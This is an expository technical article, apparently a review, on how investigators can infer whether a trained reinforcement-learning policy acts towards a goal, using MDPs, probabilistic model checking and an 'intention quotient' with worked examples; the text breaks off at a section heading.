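# Intentional behaviour in Markov decision processes: finding the goals of a trained policy

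## What it means for an agent to act towards a state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it can meet. A policy can drive a car or send a robot round a warehouse, but it contains no list of goals and no reasons for the actions. If the car hits a pedestrian, an investigator may want to know whether the car was working towards the collision or only failing to avoid it.

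Researchers usually study such questions using Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of decision-making when outcomes are partly random. The ideas come from the philosophy of action, optimal control theory, and an older kind of AI program that stored its intentions explicitly. These traditions disagree about what an intention is, and some of their disagreements remain unresolved.

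### The vocabulary of Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. A state is one way the world can be, including everything available to the agent when it decides. An action is anything the agent can do. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The model's main simplification, called the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

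A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, only chance can make runs from the same state differ. Each run produces a trace, which is a sequence of states s₁, s₂, s₃, … in which some action can lead from each state to the next.

The target set T is a chosen set of states, such as all those in which a car touches a pedestrian. The reachability probability p(π, s, T) is the probability that a trace which starts in s and follows π ever enters T, and pmax(s, T) is the highest such probability under any policy. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, Cano Córdoba (2025) computes both with probabilistic model checking, which derives the probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from sample runs.

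Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that the agent receives after each transition. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards, and the purpose of training is to find a policy that maximises it. Reachability is a special case. If the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it enters T and 0 otherwise, with no discount, the value of any state outside T is the probability of reaching T from it.

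Q-learning, a classic training method, illustrates how training encodes a goal in an agent's behaviour. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry for the state and action just used towards the reward received plus the discounted highest entry in the next state's row. Over many steps, a distant reward comes to affect the entries for earlier states. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest entry in its current state's row.

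The reward function is part of the training program and is not stored in the trained policy. The policy records only which action has the highest value in each state, and different reward functions can produce the same policy. For example, doubling every reward doubles every value in the table but doesn't change which action has the highest value in each state. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, whose numbers are harder to interpret and which also contains no written goal.

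### Programs that store their intentions

In an earlier tradition, researchers built agents whose goals anyone could look up. The tradition began with the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of human planning. He argued that people have limited time and attention and cannot reconsider all their options at every moment, so they settle on a plan, which narrows what they still have to think about. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalised this commitment in logic as a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is out of reach. Later in the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the main formal model of agents with beliefs about the world, desires for how it should be, and intentions. They defined an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed itself to reaching.

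A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program runs in a loop. A deliberation component selects an intention based on the current beliefs and desires. A second component finds a plan for it, often from a library the programmers wrote in advance. The program carries out the plan until the plan succeeds or stops working, or until the intention no longer looks achievable or worthwhile. Then it deliberates again.

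*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) points out that an investigator can read the intentions of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program off its code. A learned policy has no part where an investigator could look them up. A BDI program's stored intention also does not depend on success. A BDI robot that pushes all day at a locked door still has the open door listed among its intentions, at least until it concludes that the door will not open.

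### Translating between intentions and policies

In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) showed that a translation exists between BDI agents and MDP agents. Two such agents in the same environment share their states, actions and transition probabilities, so the translation has to relate the BDI agent's intentions to the MDP agent's policy. Simari and Parsons use "intention" for a state that the agent has committed to bringing about, and "i-plan" for the sequence of actions it plans to take to reach that state. An i-plan obeys a policy if both prescribe the same action in every state along the planned path.

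The central result is that if the policy is optimal, and the BDI agent also chooses its intentions and plans optimally, then every i-plan obeys the policy. In a deterministic environment, this is because the optimal policy takes the best path to the best goal, and the BDI agent picks the most rewarding goal and then the most rewarding path to it. The two follow the same route unless they break ties between equally good states differently.

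When actions can go wrong, the BDI agent has to pick the goal with the highest expected utility, so it must weigh how much effort success would take and how likely it is before it has made a plan. Simari and Parsons think this is why BDI programs struggle to act optimally. The result also extends to agents that cannot observe their state with certainty, if probability distributions over states replace the states themselves.

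Constructing a policy from intentions is less demanding than inferring intentions from a policy. One can assign rising values to the states along a planned path (1, 2 and 3 in one of the paper's examples) and use a standard algorithm to spread those values to the surrounding states. The resulting policy follows the plan and heads back to it after a slip. The method works even if the plan is poor.

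An investigator has to work in the opposite direction, from the policy to its goals, with no guarantee that the policy is optimal. The proof relies on the claim that the policy heads for the best goal by the best path, and a suboptimal policy may do neither. Simari and Parsons offer a procedure that works on any policy. It starts in the current state and follows the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely outcome, until the value of the states reaches a local peak. The state at that peak is the intention. The resulting plans always follow the policy, but Simari and Parsons acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the plans are any good.

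Fitting values to an agent's behaviour can misidentify its goal. A robot whose training stopped too early might drive into a corner on its way to the charging station and stay there. If we fit values to this behaviour, the corner gets the highest value, and the procedure returns it as the robot's intention. The procedure finds where the robot's path ends, but we can infer from this where the robot was trying to go only if its policy is optimal.

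### Intention as the best possible attempt

Cano Córdoba takes the correspondence for optimal agents as the basis for a definition that dispenses with plans. Suppose that the agent knows its environment perfectly and that its training succeeded completely. Then a policy π intends the target set T if and only if

p(π, s, T) = pmax(s, T) for every state s.

When an agent acts towards T, no other policy would give it a better chance of reaching T, wherever it starts. The investigator may limit the comparison to a set of reasonable policies. For a car, this set might exclude any policy that stops when nobody is near the road.

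Two years earlier, Cano Córdoba and colleagues had stated the equation more cautiously, as a necessary condition for intention but not a sufficient one. The caution was justified, because every policy reaches the set of all states with probability 1, so under the "if and only if" wording every policy intends it. The same is true of any outcome the agent cannot prevent. A policy can also satisfy the equation by luck, since a random choice is sometimes the best one. The thesis allows for this in practice. Cano Córdoba says only that a policy shows evidence of intentional behaviour, and does not claim to have found the intention itself, because an MDP leaves out what the agent believes.

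The equation is also too strict, because an agent can work towards T and still fall short of the maximum. Cano Córdoba lists three possible reasons: the agent's training ended early, it has other goals that conflict with T, or the model it trained in differs from the world it acts in.

Ordinary discounting adds a fourth reason. Suppose T is the only source of reward, worth 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.9. A ten-step route that succeeds with probability 0.99 has a value of about 0.38, and a five-step route that succeeds with probability 0.80 has a value of about 0.52. A perfectly trained agent takes the five-step route, which is less likely to arrive, and so fails the definition even though training rewarded only T. A usable test has to accept policies that come close to the maximum probability of arrival, and the intention quotient scores how close they come.

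### Working backwards from an intended end state

Active inference, by contrast, treats the intended state as part of the agent. It is a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. Its agents have a model of how hidden states of the world produce their observations. They rate a course of action by its expected free energy, which combines risk (the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes) with ambiguity (how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state).

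Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) sort behaviour into three grades in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*. Reactive behaviour responds to the present state without looking ahead. In "sentient" behaviour, a technical term that does not imply feeling, the agent selects actions by their predicted sensory consequences. Intentional behaviour also has an end state that the agent intends to reach, which is a hidden state in its model rather than an observation.

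The agent uses the intended state to rule out paths. It starts at that state and marks every state from which a single action can lead there. It then marks every state from which a single action can lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it has marked its current state. In an example maze from Friston and colleagues, the agent finds in this way that the intended state is 12 steps away, so its next state must be one from which it can get there in 11. It treats all other states as dead ends by giving them a heavy penalty, and otherwise chooses as before.

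Having intended states makes a large difference to an agent's performance. Friston and colleagues gave two agents the same 100 problems from a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about rearranging balls on three pillars. Both agents looked only one step ahead. The agent that preferred outcomes resembling the target solved no problem that needed five moves or more, while the agent with an intended arrangement solved all 100. In a hard version of Pong, an agent without intended states managed rallies of four returns at most. It played fluently after about three minutes of simulated time when its intended states were those in which the paddle meets the ball.

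Friston and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. Their Pong simulation imitates an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play the game. They argue that nobody could have rewarded the neurons, because nobody knows what such a culture finds rewarding. The experimenters instead delivered unpredictable noise after each miss. More generally, they argue that the simulated agents never receive a reward, and that reinforcement learning defines goals through a reward function, while active inference can define them directly as states.

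The argument about neurons has some force, although a defender of reinforcement learning could describe the noise as a punishment. But the conclusion does not hold for intentional behaviour in general, and the strongest evidence against it comes from a group that included Karl Friston himself. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes backward induction, planning from a goal back to the present, as one of the main ways to find reward-maximising policies, and traces it to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess.

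In an MDP with a fixed number of steps, the optimal policies are exactly those that backward induction can construct. A recursive form of active inference coincides with backward induction if the agent knows the transition probabilities and prefers only the most rewarding states. The standard form of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead.

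The procedure in the 2023 paper differs from textbook backward induction, as Friston and colleagues say. When it marks states, it checks only whether a transition's probability is above some small threshold and ignores how probable the transition is, so it takes little computation. Reinforcement learning can still produce the same behaviour, because a discounted reward of 1 for reaching the intended arrangement also makes the shortest solution of the Hanoi puzzle optimal.

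Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that specifying an active-inference agent's preferences is in effect designing a reward function, and that active inference and reinforcement learning have more in common than their advocates often claim. The paper's experiments cannot show otherwise, because they compare active-inference agents only with one another. The label "reactive" also fits a lookup table much better than it fits model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent simulates possible futures before it acts.

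Two agents can take the same action in every state through different mechanisms. One represents an end state and works backwards from it, while the other looks up its actions in a table filled in during training. Friston and colleagues would call only the planner intentional. The perfect-information definition classifies both agents the same way because it depends only on their actions.

### Three questions in one word

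Much of this disagreement comes from using "intention" for answers to different questions. One question is what the policy brings about. This can be answered with reachability probabilities, which require only the policy and a model of the environment.

An outcome can be likely under an agent's policy without being the agent's reason for acting. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in her 1957 book *Intention*, distinguished the intention with which someone acts from an intention for the future and from acting intentionally. Cano Córdoba illustrates the first of these with a writer who types in order to finish a thesis. Typing also wears out the keyboard, and does so more reliably than it finishes theses, but nobody types for that purpose. To establish that an outcome mattered to the choice, one has to ask whether the agent would have chosen differently if that outcome had not been at stake.

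The remaining question is what plan, if any, the agent represents internally. The designers of a BDI program or an active-inference agent can answer this because they wrote the plan or built the mechanism that computes it. For a trained neural network, someone has to examine the network's internals to find out.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A lookup table can bring about an outcome almost every time without containing a plan, and the robot at the locked door does not achieve its outcome even though it has a plan.

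### A robot, a parcel and a vase

An invented example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. A delivery robot has to take a parcel across a house with a vase near the shortest route. The robot chooses once among three actions, each with a fixed probability of reaching the destination and a fixed probability of breaking the vase.

| Action | Reaches the destination | Breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|
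| Short route | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Long route | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ramming through | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The robot takes the short route.

The MDP for this example has one starting state, three actions, and end states that differ in whether the robot arrived and whether the vase broke. The policy only specifies what the robot does in the starting state. Two obvious target sets are the end states at the destination and the end states with a broken vase. These sets overlap because the robot can arrive and break the vase on the same trip.

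The search procedure of Simari and Parsons returns the delivered parcel and the broken vase together as one intention, because the most likely result of the short route is that the robot arrives and breaks the vase. These events have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, so they occur together with a probability of at least 0.55. Most observers would guess instead that the robot is aiming for the destination and that the damage is incidental. They may be right, but the robot's choice of route doesn't establish it, since a robot rewarded only for arriving would take the same route as one that also received a smaller reward for breaking the vase.

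## Scoring a policy against a named goal

Suppose an investigator already suspects a particular target, such as the broken vase. The probability that the agent reaches it says little by itself. A car that hits a pedestrian with probability 0.3 may be doing all it can to cause the collision or all it can to prevent it, depending on what other policies could have achieved on the same road. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore compare three probabilities: the agent's own reachability probability p, and the highest and lowest, pmax and pmin, that any policy in the comparison set achieves from the same state. They combine these into two scores:

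agency = pmax − pmin

intention quotient = (p − pmin) / (pmax − pmin)

Agency, or "scope of agency" in the 2023 paper, measures how much the choice of policy can affect the outcome. The intention quotient scores the agent from 0, for the policy least likely to reach the target, to 1, for the most likely. A quotient near 1 is evidence that the agent works towards the target, and this evidence is stronger when agency is higher.

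The quotient divides by agency, so it is undefined when agency is 0. The set of all states has agency 0, so it no longer poses the problem it did for the perfect-information definition.

### The model and the target set

The first step is to model the agent's environment as an MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the procedure with Storm, an open-source model checker, and Orchard, a children's board game. The players throw a die and pick fruit from four trees, and they win if they empty the trees before a raven arrives. Four faces of the die each name a fruit, and a fifth moves the raven. The sixth lets the players choose the fruit, which is the only decision in the game. The model has about 22,500 states, which differ in the fruit left, the raven's position and the last throw.

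The second step is to write the target set as a condition that a program can check in any state. In Orchard, the players have won if no fruit is left and the raven has not arrived, and every state that meets this condition gets the label "PlayersWon". Given the query `Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"]`, Storm computes the highest probability, over all policies, of ever entering a state with that label, which is 0.6314. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest probability.

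Some models identify their states only by number, which makes such conditions hard to write. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) addresses this problem in a model of intensive-care patients. The program looks up the clinical observation behind each number and labels the state according to rules the user has written.

Both scores depend on the model's transition probabilities, and small errors in these can matter a great deal. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, rather than exactly 1/6, the best achievable chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. They note that this variation affects the outcome much more than the players' strategy does. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the method needs a correct model and that in many cases nobody has one.

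### The comparison set and the policy

Next, the investigator decides which policies to compare the agent with. The default is all of them, but some make poor standards. Cano Córdoba and colleagues, for example, exclude policies that make the car stop needlessly. A car that never moves hits nobody, so including it would lower pmin and raise the quotient of any car that drives normally.

An investigator can also restrict the set of policies by performance. Storm accepts queries with several objectives, and Volk and colleagues used such a query to find the longest expected game among policies that win Orchard with a probability of at least 0.6. An investigator could also ask for the highest probability of breaking the vase among policies that still deliver the parcel 90% of the time.

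A third restriction is to compare the agent only with policies that have the same information. The policies behind pmax can react to anything in the state, including facts the agent cannot observe, so an agent that is pursuing the goal may fall short of pmax only because it knew less. In a variant of Orchard, another player secretly takes some of the fruit before the game starts. The best policy wins with probability 0.666 if it can see the trees and 0.660 if it cannot. The gap is small here but could be larger in other problems. The restricted comparison is fairer, but no algorithm can compute the exact maximum for every problem of this kind, so the tools work with upper and lower bounds.

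The investigator also needs the agent's policy in a form that the model checker can use. A lookup table needs no conversion. If the policy chooses actions at random, the investigator averages their transition probabilities, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If the policy has finite memory, the computation time grows in proportion to the number of memory states. A policy with unknown action probabilities is the hardest case, because the investigator must first estimate them by querying the agent many times in the same state.

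### Computing the three probabilities

Model checkers usually compute reachability probabilities by value iteration. The algorithm gives each target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then updates the values of the other states in rounds. For each action in a state, it multiplies the current value of every possible next state by the probability of moving there, and adds up the results. It keeps the largest sum to find pmax, the smallest to find pmin, and the sum for the action that the agent takes to find p.

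In an invented example, a robot faces a sticking door. A gentle push opens it with probability 0.3, jams it permanently with probability 0.2, and otherwise changes nothing. A hard push opens it or jams it permanently, each with probability 0.5. The target is the open door, and the robot always pushes gently.

| Round | Highest | Lowest | Always gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
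| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.5875 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The values in round k are the probabilities of opening the door within k pushes. In the first round, a hard push has a value of 0.5 and a gentle one 0.3, so the hard push is better. In the second, the gentle push has a value of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, because half the time the robot gets another try, and it is now better than the hard push. In the limit, agency is 0.1 and the gentle robot's quotient is 1.

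The algorithm does not have to try the enormous number of possible policies one by one. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites two classical results: policies without memory or randomness are enough to attain both pmax and pmin, and the time needed to compute these values grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Linear programming can compute them exactly. According to Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), it often performs worse than value iteration on models with more than a few thousand states, and variants of value iteration are the default in Storm and PRISM, another widely used model checker.

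Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping when a round changes the values by less than, say, one millionth can give an answer that is far too low. Suppose a gentle push opens the door with probability 0.0000003, jams it with probability 0.0000002, and otherwise does nothing. The true value for always pushing gently is still 0.6, but the first round changes the value by less than a millionth, so the program stops with an answer close to 0. Brázdil and colleagues report that until about a decade ago popular model checkers had no reliable stopping rule and could end far from the true result.

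The remedy is to compute an upper bound as well and stop when the two bounds are close. The upper bound starts at 1 and moves down, but it can get stuck. If an agent can move back and forth between two states forever, each state's upper bound may stay at 1 only because the other's does. Programs therefore have to find such groups of states and treat them separately.

Errors in the probabilities matter more in computing the quotient than in most other uses, because the formula divides them by agency. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision from its default of one millionth to 0.1, the answer for Orchard fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815. If agency were only 0.05, an error of that size could move a quotient almost from one end of the scale to the other.

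Even an accurate value of p is hard to interpret without the highest and lowest values that any policy can achieve. Volk and colleagues took the policy that is best for winning Orchard and computed its probability of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrives. It was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for the best policy for collecting cherries. They did not need the lowest probability, but it is required to calculate a quotient. If the lowest were 0.70, the quotient would be about 0.3, and if it were 0.40, the quotient would be about 0.7.

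### Neural policies

A neural network takes a description of the state and returns an action, but a model checker needs transition probabilities. In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues named translating the network into a policy as an obstacle to using their method. Gross, Jansen and colleagues had already presented a tool for this in *COOL-MC* (2022), provided someone has written the environment as an MDP.

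COOL-MC starts in the initial state and queries the network for an action. It adds the states this action can lead to, queries the network in each of them, and continues until no new states appear. Because the network determines the action in each state, the result is a Markov chain, a model with transition probabilities but no actions. Storm computes p on this chain. The method works with any network architecture because it uses only the network's outputs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a similar approach for networks that select actions at random.

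The chain can be much smaller than the MDP because it leaves out everything the policy never does. In a taxi problem, the MDP has 8,576 states and the chain only 252. In a larger test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The MDP had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain had a million states but only 29 million transitions. COOL-MC built it in 52 minutes and Storm checked it in 4, but on a 12 × 12 grid the check failed too.

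This saving applies to only one of the three probabilities. The chain omits the actions the network rejected, so an investigator still needs the MDP to compute pmax and pmin. On that laptop, the investigator could compute how often the agent collides in the 10 × 10 grid, but not whether that figure is high or low for the environment. An algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues partly solves this problem. It explores the parts of the MDP that seem most relevant and maintains upper and lower bounds on the probability. For some models, the bounds become tight after the algorithm has built only a small fraction of the states.

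When the MDP is small, published figures can be enough to score a trained network. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The network that Gross and colleagues trained falls into a hole with probability 0.18, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.82 if every run ends in a hole or at the goal. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal as 0.822. The lowest is 0, because an agent next to the goal can choose to move directly away from it and never slips backwards. The network therefore has a quotient of about 1, with an agency of 0.82.

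Counting how often a network picks the same action as an optimal policy is an unreliable way to score it against a goal. Gross had language models write the weights of small networks for the taxi problem and then checked the networks with COOL-MC. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but satisfied its safety requirement with probability 0. Two others chose one in only 39% of the states, yet completed both taxi jobs with probability 1. This can happen because most states never arise under a given policy, and a single bad action in a state that always arises can make every run fail.

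The policy that COOL-MC checks can also differ slightly from the network. When the network selects an action that the current state does not allow, COOL-MC substitutes the first permitted action in alphabetical order. If the deployed system handles such cases differently, the investigator has to build that system's rule into the model or risk scoring a different policy from the one deployed.

### When to sample instead

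Exact checking fails when the model is too large, which for value iteration usually means more than a few million states, or when the investigator has a simulator but no transition probabilities. In either case, the investigator can run the agent many times and count how often it reaches the target. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Gros and colleagues did this for neural policies. The network supplies an action at every step of the simulation, so the investigator doesn't have to build the Markov chain but still needs a runnable model of the environment.

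The number of runs depends on the accuracy required. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a classical bound: ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to keep the error below ε except with probability δ. For an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, that is 18,445 runs. The paper recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which gives the same guarantee with fewer runs. It also reports that many tools use textbook approximations whose confidence intervals miss the true value more often than the tools claim.

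Because the quotient is divided by agency, estimating it takes more runs when agency is low. Suppose pmax and pmin are known exactly and the investigator wants the quotient to within 0.1. If agency is 0.45, p must be accurate to within 0.045, and the bound requires 911 runs. If agency is 0.05, p must be accurate to within 0.005, which requires 73,778 runs.

Runs without a time limit raise another problem, because a run that has not yet reached the target might still do so. The simulator can safely end such a run only once it detects that the run has entered a region with no target states and no exit. This generally requires storing the visited states, which uses much of the memory that sampling was meant to save.

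Sampling is least reliable for estimating the extremes, pmax and pmin. Brázdil and colleagues point out that taking the best of many sampled policies gives only a lower bound on pmax, since the search may have missed a better one. If the estimate of pmax is too low, the quotient is too high, and the agent looks more intent on the target than it is. Overestimating pmin makes it look less intent. Brázdil and colleagues have an algorithm that learns statistical upper and lower bounds on pmax from samples alone, but they present it mainly as proof that such guarantees are possible.

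### From single states to a verdict

A single state provides little evidence, so Cano Córdoba extends both scores to sets of states, such as the states along a trace or all the states within some distance of the target. Restricting the set by distance is useful when most of the environment is irrelevant. For example, how a car responds to walls shows only when a wall is near. The agency of a set is the average of its states' agencies, and its quotient is the average of their quotients, weighted by agency.

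Two states with agencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and quotients of 0.2 and 1.0 show why the weights matter. The plain average of the quotients is 0.60, which suggests a mild tendency towards the target. The weighted average is (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.28. It is lower because the agent mostly steered away from the target in the first state, where it had nearly full control of the outcome, and did everything it could to reach the target only in the second, where its choices had little effect.

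Agency times quotient is p − pmin, so the weighted average simplifies to the sum of p − pmin over all the states, divided by the sum of pmax − pmin. This is the share of the available influence that the agent used in the target's favour. States with no agency add nothing to either sum, so it doesn't matter that they have no quotient.

To reach a verdict, the investigator sets one threshold for agency and two for the quotient. If agency was at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases, they considered the evidence insufficient. The thesis describes these values as reasonable but arbitrary, and recommends that everyone involved agree on the thresholds in advance and adapt them to the purpose, much as criminal courts demand stronger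 proof than civil ones.

An average ignores the order of events, which matters for commitment. Cohen and Levesque tried to capture this feature of intention with persistent goals. Cano Córdoba calls an agent committed to a target along a trace if, from some state onwards, its quotient stays above a high threshold while the target is open. A target is open when pmax is not close to 0 and pmin is not close to 1. A committed agent may therefore give up on a target that has become almost unreachable, or turn to something else once it is almost certain to reach the target.

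Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. In every investigation of harm that has already happened, the trace ends in the target set. In its last state pmin is 1, so the target is no longer open and the condition on the quotient does not apply. If "from some state onwards" can begin at that last state, every agent with such a trace counts as committed, even one that resisted until the end. It is more informative to measure how early the unbroken run of high quotients begins, counting only states in which the target was open.

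### Reaching and avoiding

An investigator may want to know whether an agent was trying to keep out of the target set, and this takes no new computation. The probability of avoiding the set is 1 − p, which is at most 1 − pmin and at least 1 − pmax. Agency is therefore the same as before, and the quotient for avoidance is

((1 − p) − (1 − pmax)) / ((1 − pmin) − (1 − pmax)) = (pmax − p) / (pmax − pmin) = 1 − (p − pmin) / (pmax − pmin).

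The quotient for avoiding a set is one minus the quotient for reaching it. An agent with a quotient of 0.1 for a collision therefore has a quotient of 0.9 for avoiding it, which is evidence that it tried to prevent the collision. This makes "non-intentional" a misleading name for quotients below 0.25, because the name implies only that the agent didn't try to cause the collision. Cano Córdoba expects reckless or negligent agents, which pay no attention to the harm, to score in the middle of the scale, where the thresholds above give a verdict of insufficient evidence.

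### The robot's scores depend on the comparison set

The invented delivery robot shows how much the comparison set matters. The robot takes the short route, which reaches the destination with probability 0.95 and breaks the vase with probability 0.60. Across the three actions, the probability of arriving ranges from 0.50 to 0.95, so the destination has an agency of 0.45 and a quotient of 1. The probability of breaking the vase ranges from 0.10 to 1.00, so the vase has an agency of 0.90 and a quotient of (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.56.

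In a second version, the investigator decides that no reasonable robot would ram through the house and removes that action from the comparison set. In a third version, the investigator keeps all three actions and adds a fourth, staying still, with which the robot never arrives or breaks anything.

| Comparison set | Destination agency | Destination quotient | Vase agency | Vase quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
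| All three actions | 0.45 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Without ramming | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All three and staying put | 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The robot does the same thing in all three comparisons, but the results differ under the thresholds of Cano Córdoba and colleagues. The first comparison is inconclusive for both targets. The second gives evidence that the robot works towards breaking the vase, but shows too little agency to conclude anything about the destination. The third gives evidence that the robot works towards the destination, but is inconclusive for the vase.

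Removing policies from the comparison can never increase agency, but it can raise or lower the quotient. If the investigator removes the policies most likely to reach the target, pmax falls and the quotient rises, as happens in the vase example when ramming is excluded. A manufacturer accused of building a vase-breaking robot would therefore want to include the most destructive policies imaginable, while an accuser would want to exclude them as unreasonable, and both could present their choice as common sense.

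Restricting the comparison by performance, as in the query about policies that deliver 90% of the time, seems less arbitrary, but policies without randomness may then no longer attain the extremes. A robot that always rams fails the requirement, but one that rams one time in nine and otherwise takes the short route just meets it. That robot breaks the vase with probability 0.64, so the vase's quotient is 0.92 instead of 1. The investigator therefore has to decide whether a randomized policy is a fair standard.

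*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. The paper uses "agency" in a broader sense, to mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and holds that one can measure it only relative to a frame of reference. If this is right, no comparison set is correct for every purpose. The investigator can still choose and justify the set before computing any scores, as the thesis recommends for the thresholds, and report whether other reasonable choices give the same verdict.

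### A random walker that seems to intend everything

The second failure comes from the lack of a time limit, not from the comparison set. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a target as reached however long it takes. The following counterexample is also invented and does not appear in their work. An agent on a ring of four cells moves at every step to one of the two neighbouring cells, with equal probability.

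Given unlimited time, this random walker visits every cell with probability 1. Another policy could avoid any one of the other three cells forever by moving back and forth between the starting cell and a neighbour. So for each of those three cells, pmax is 1, pmin is 0 and p is 1. Agency is therefore as high as possible and the quotient is 1, which would count as strong evidence that the random walker intends to reach each of the three cells.

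The problem extends beyond coin tossing. If an environment has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other, a policy that gives every action some probability will eventually visit every state. Reinforcement learning often adds a little randomness so that the agent tries new actions. A policy that keeps some of this randomness after training would have a quotient of 1 for every target it could have avoided.

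A time limit helps only if it is tight. The walker reaches the opposite cell within two steps only if both moves go in the same direction, which happens with probability 0.5. The best policy always gets there and the worst never does, so the quotient falls to 0.5, as expected for an agent indifferent to the goal. With four steps the quotient is 0.75, enough to count as evidence of intention, and with six it is 0.875.

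A tight limit can also give a low score to an agent that does have the goal. The robot at the sticking door always pushes gently, which is the best policy when there is no limit. Within two pushes, it opens the door with probability 0.45. The table of rounds shows that this is the lowest probability any policy achieves in that time, so the robot's quotient drops from 1 to 0. The highest probability, 0.55, comes from pushing gently first and then hard, which requires the robot to know how many pushes it has left. Volk and colleagues mention that limits of this kind can require policies that depend on the past. Including the number of remaining steps in the state can handle this, but the model then grows with the length of the limit.

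A gentler alternative is to discount later arrivals. The score is then the average of γ^N instead of the probability of arriving, where N is the number of steps until arrival and a run that never arrives counts as 0. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that this amounts to giving the agent a random deadline. With γ = 0.9, for instance, the deadline arrives with probability 0.1 at each step.

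Discounting at this rate is too weak to bring the walker's quotient below 0.75. After two steps the walker has either reached the opposite cell or returned to where it started, so its discounted value for that cell, x, satisfies x = 0.81 × (0.5 + 0.5x), which gives x = 0.68. The best policy has a value of 0.81 and the worst a value of 0, so the walker's quotient is 0.84. A quotient below 0.75 requires γ to be less than about 0.82. A γ close to 1 brings the original problem back, because discounted reachability then approaches undiscounted reachability, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves.

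Discounting is most justified when the agent was trained with it. The earlier agent, which prefers a five-step route with a success probability of 0.80 to a ten-step route with 0.99, is an example. If it could also have stayed at home, its quotient without discounting is 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81, even though it was rewarded only for arriving. At the discount rate used in training, its quotient is 1. An investigator who does not know that rate can compute the quotient for several limits or discount rates and compare it each time with a random policy's. If the agent does no better than the random policy, even a high quotient is not evidence of a goal.

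## Testing changed scenarios when one event is not enough

After an accident, an investigator usually has a single trace, and its scores may not show whether the agent acted intentionally. If the road was icy and a parked truck hid the pedestrian, almost any driver might have hit them, so agency is low and even a high quotient is weak evidence. On a clear road, agency may be high, but the quotient can still fall between the two thresholds. Computing the probabilities more precisely doesn't help in either case, because the trace contains too few moments at which the agent's choices both mattered and gave clear evidence for or against intent.

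Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore also ask how the agent would have behaved in other situations, for example on a dry road or without the truck. Each of these counterfactual scenarios is a variant of the observed trace with some circumstances changed. Lawyers ask human drivers such questions too, and the drivers may lie or not know the answer, but an investigator who has the agent's policy can compute how the agent would have behaved.

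### The loop

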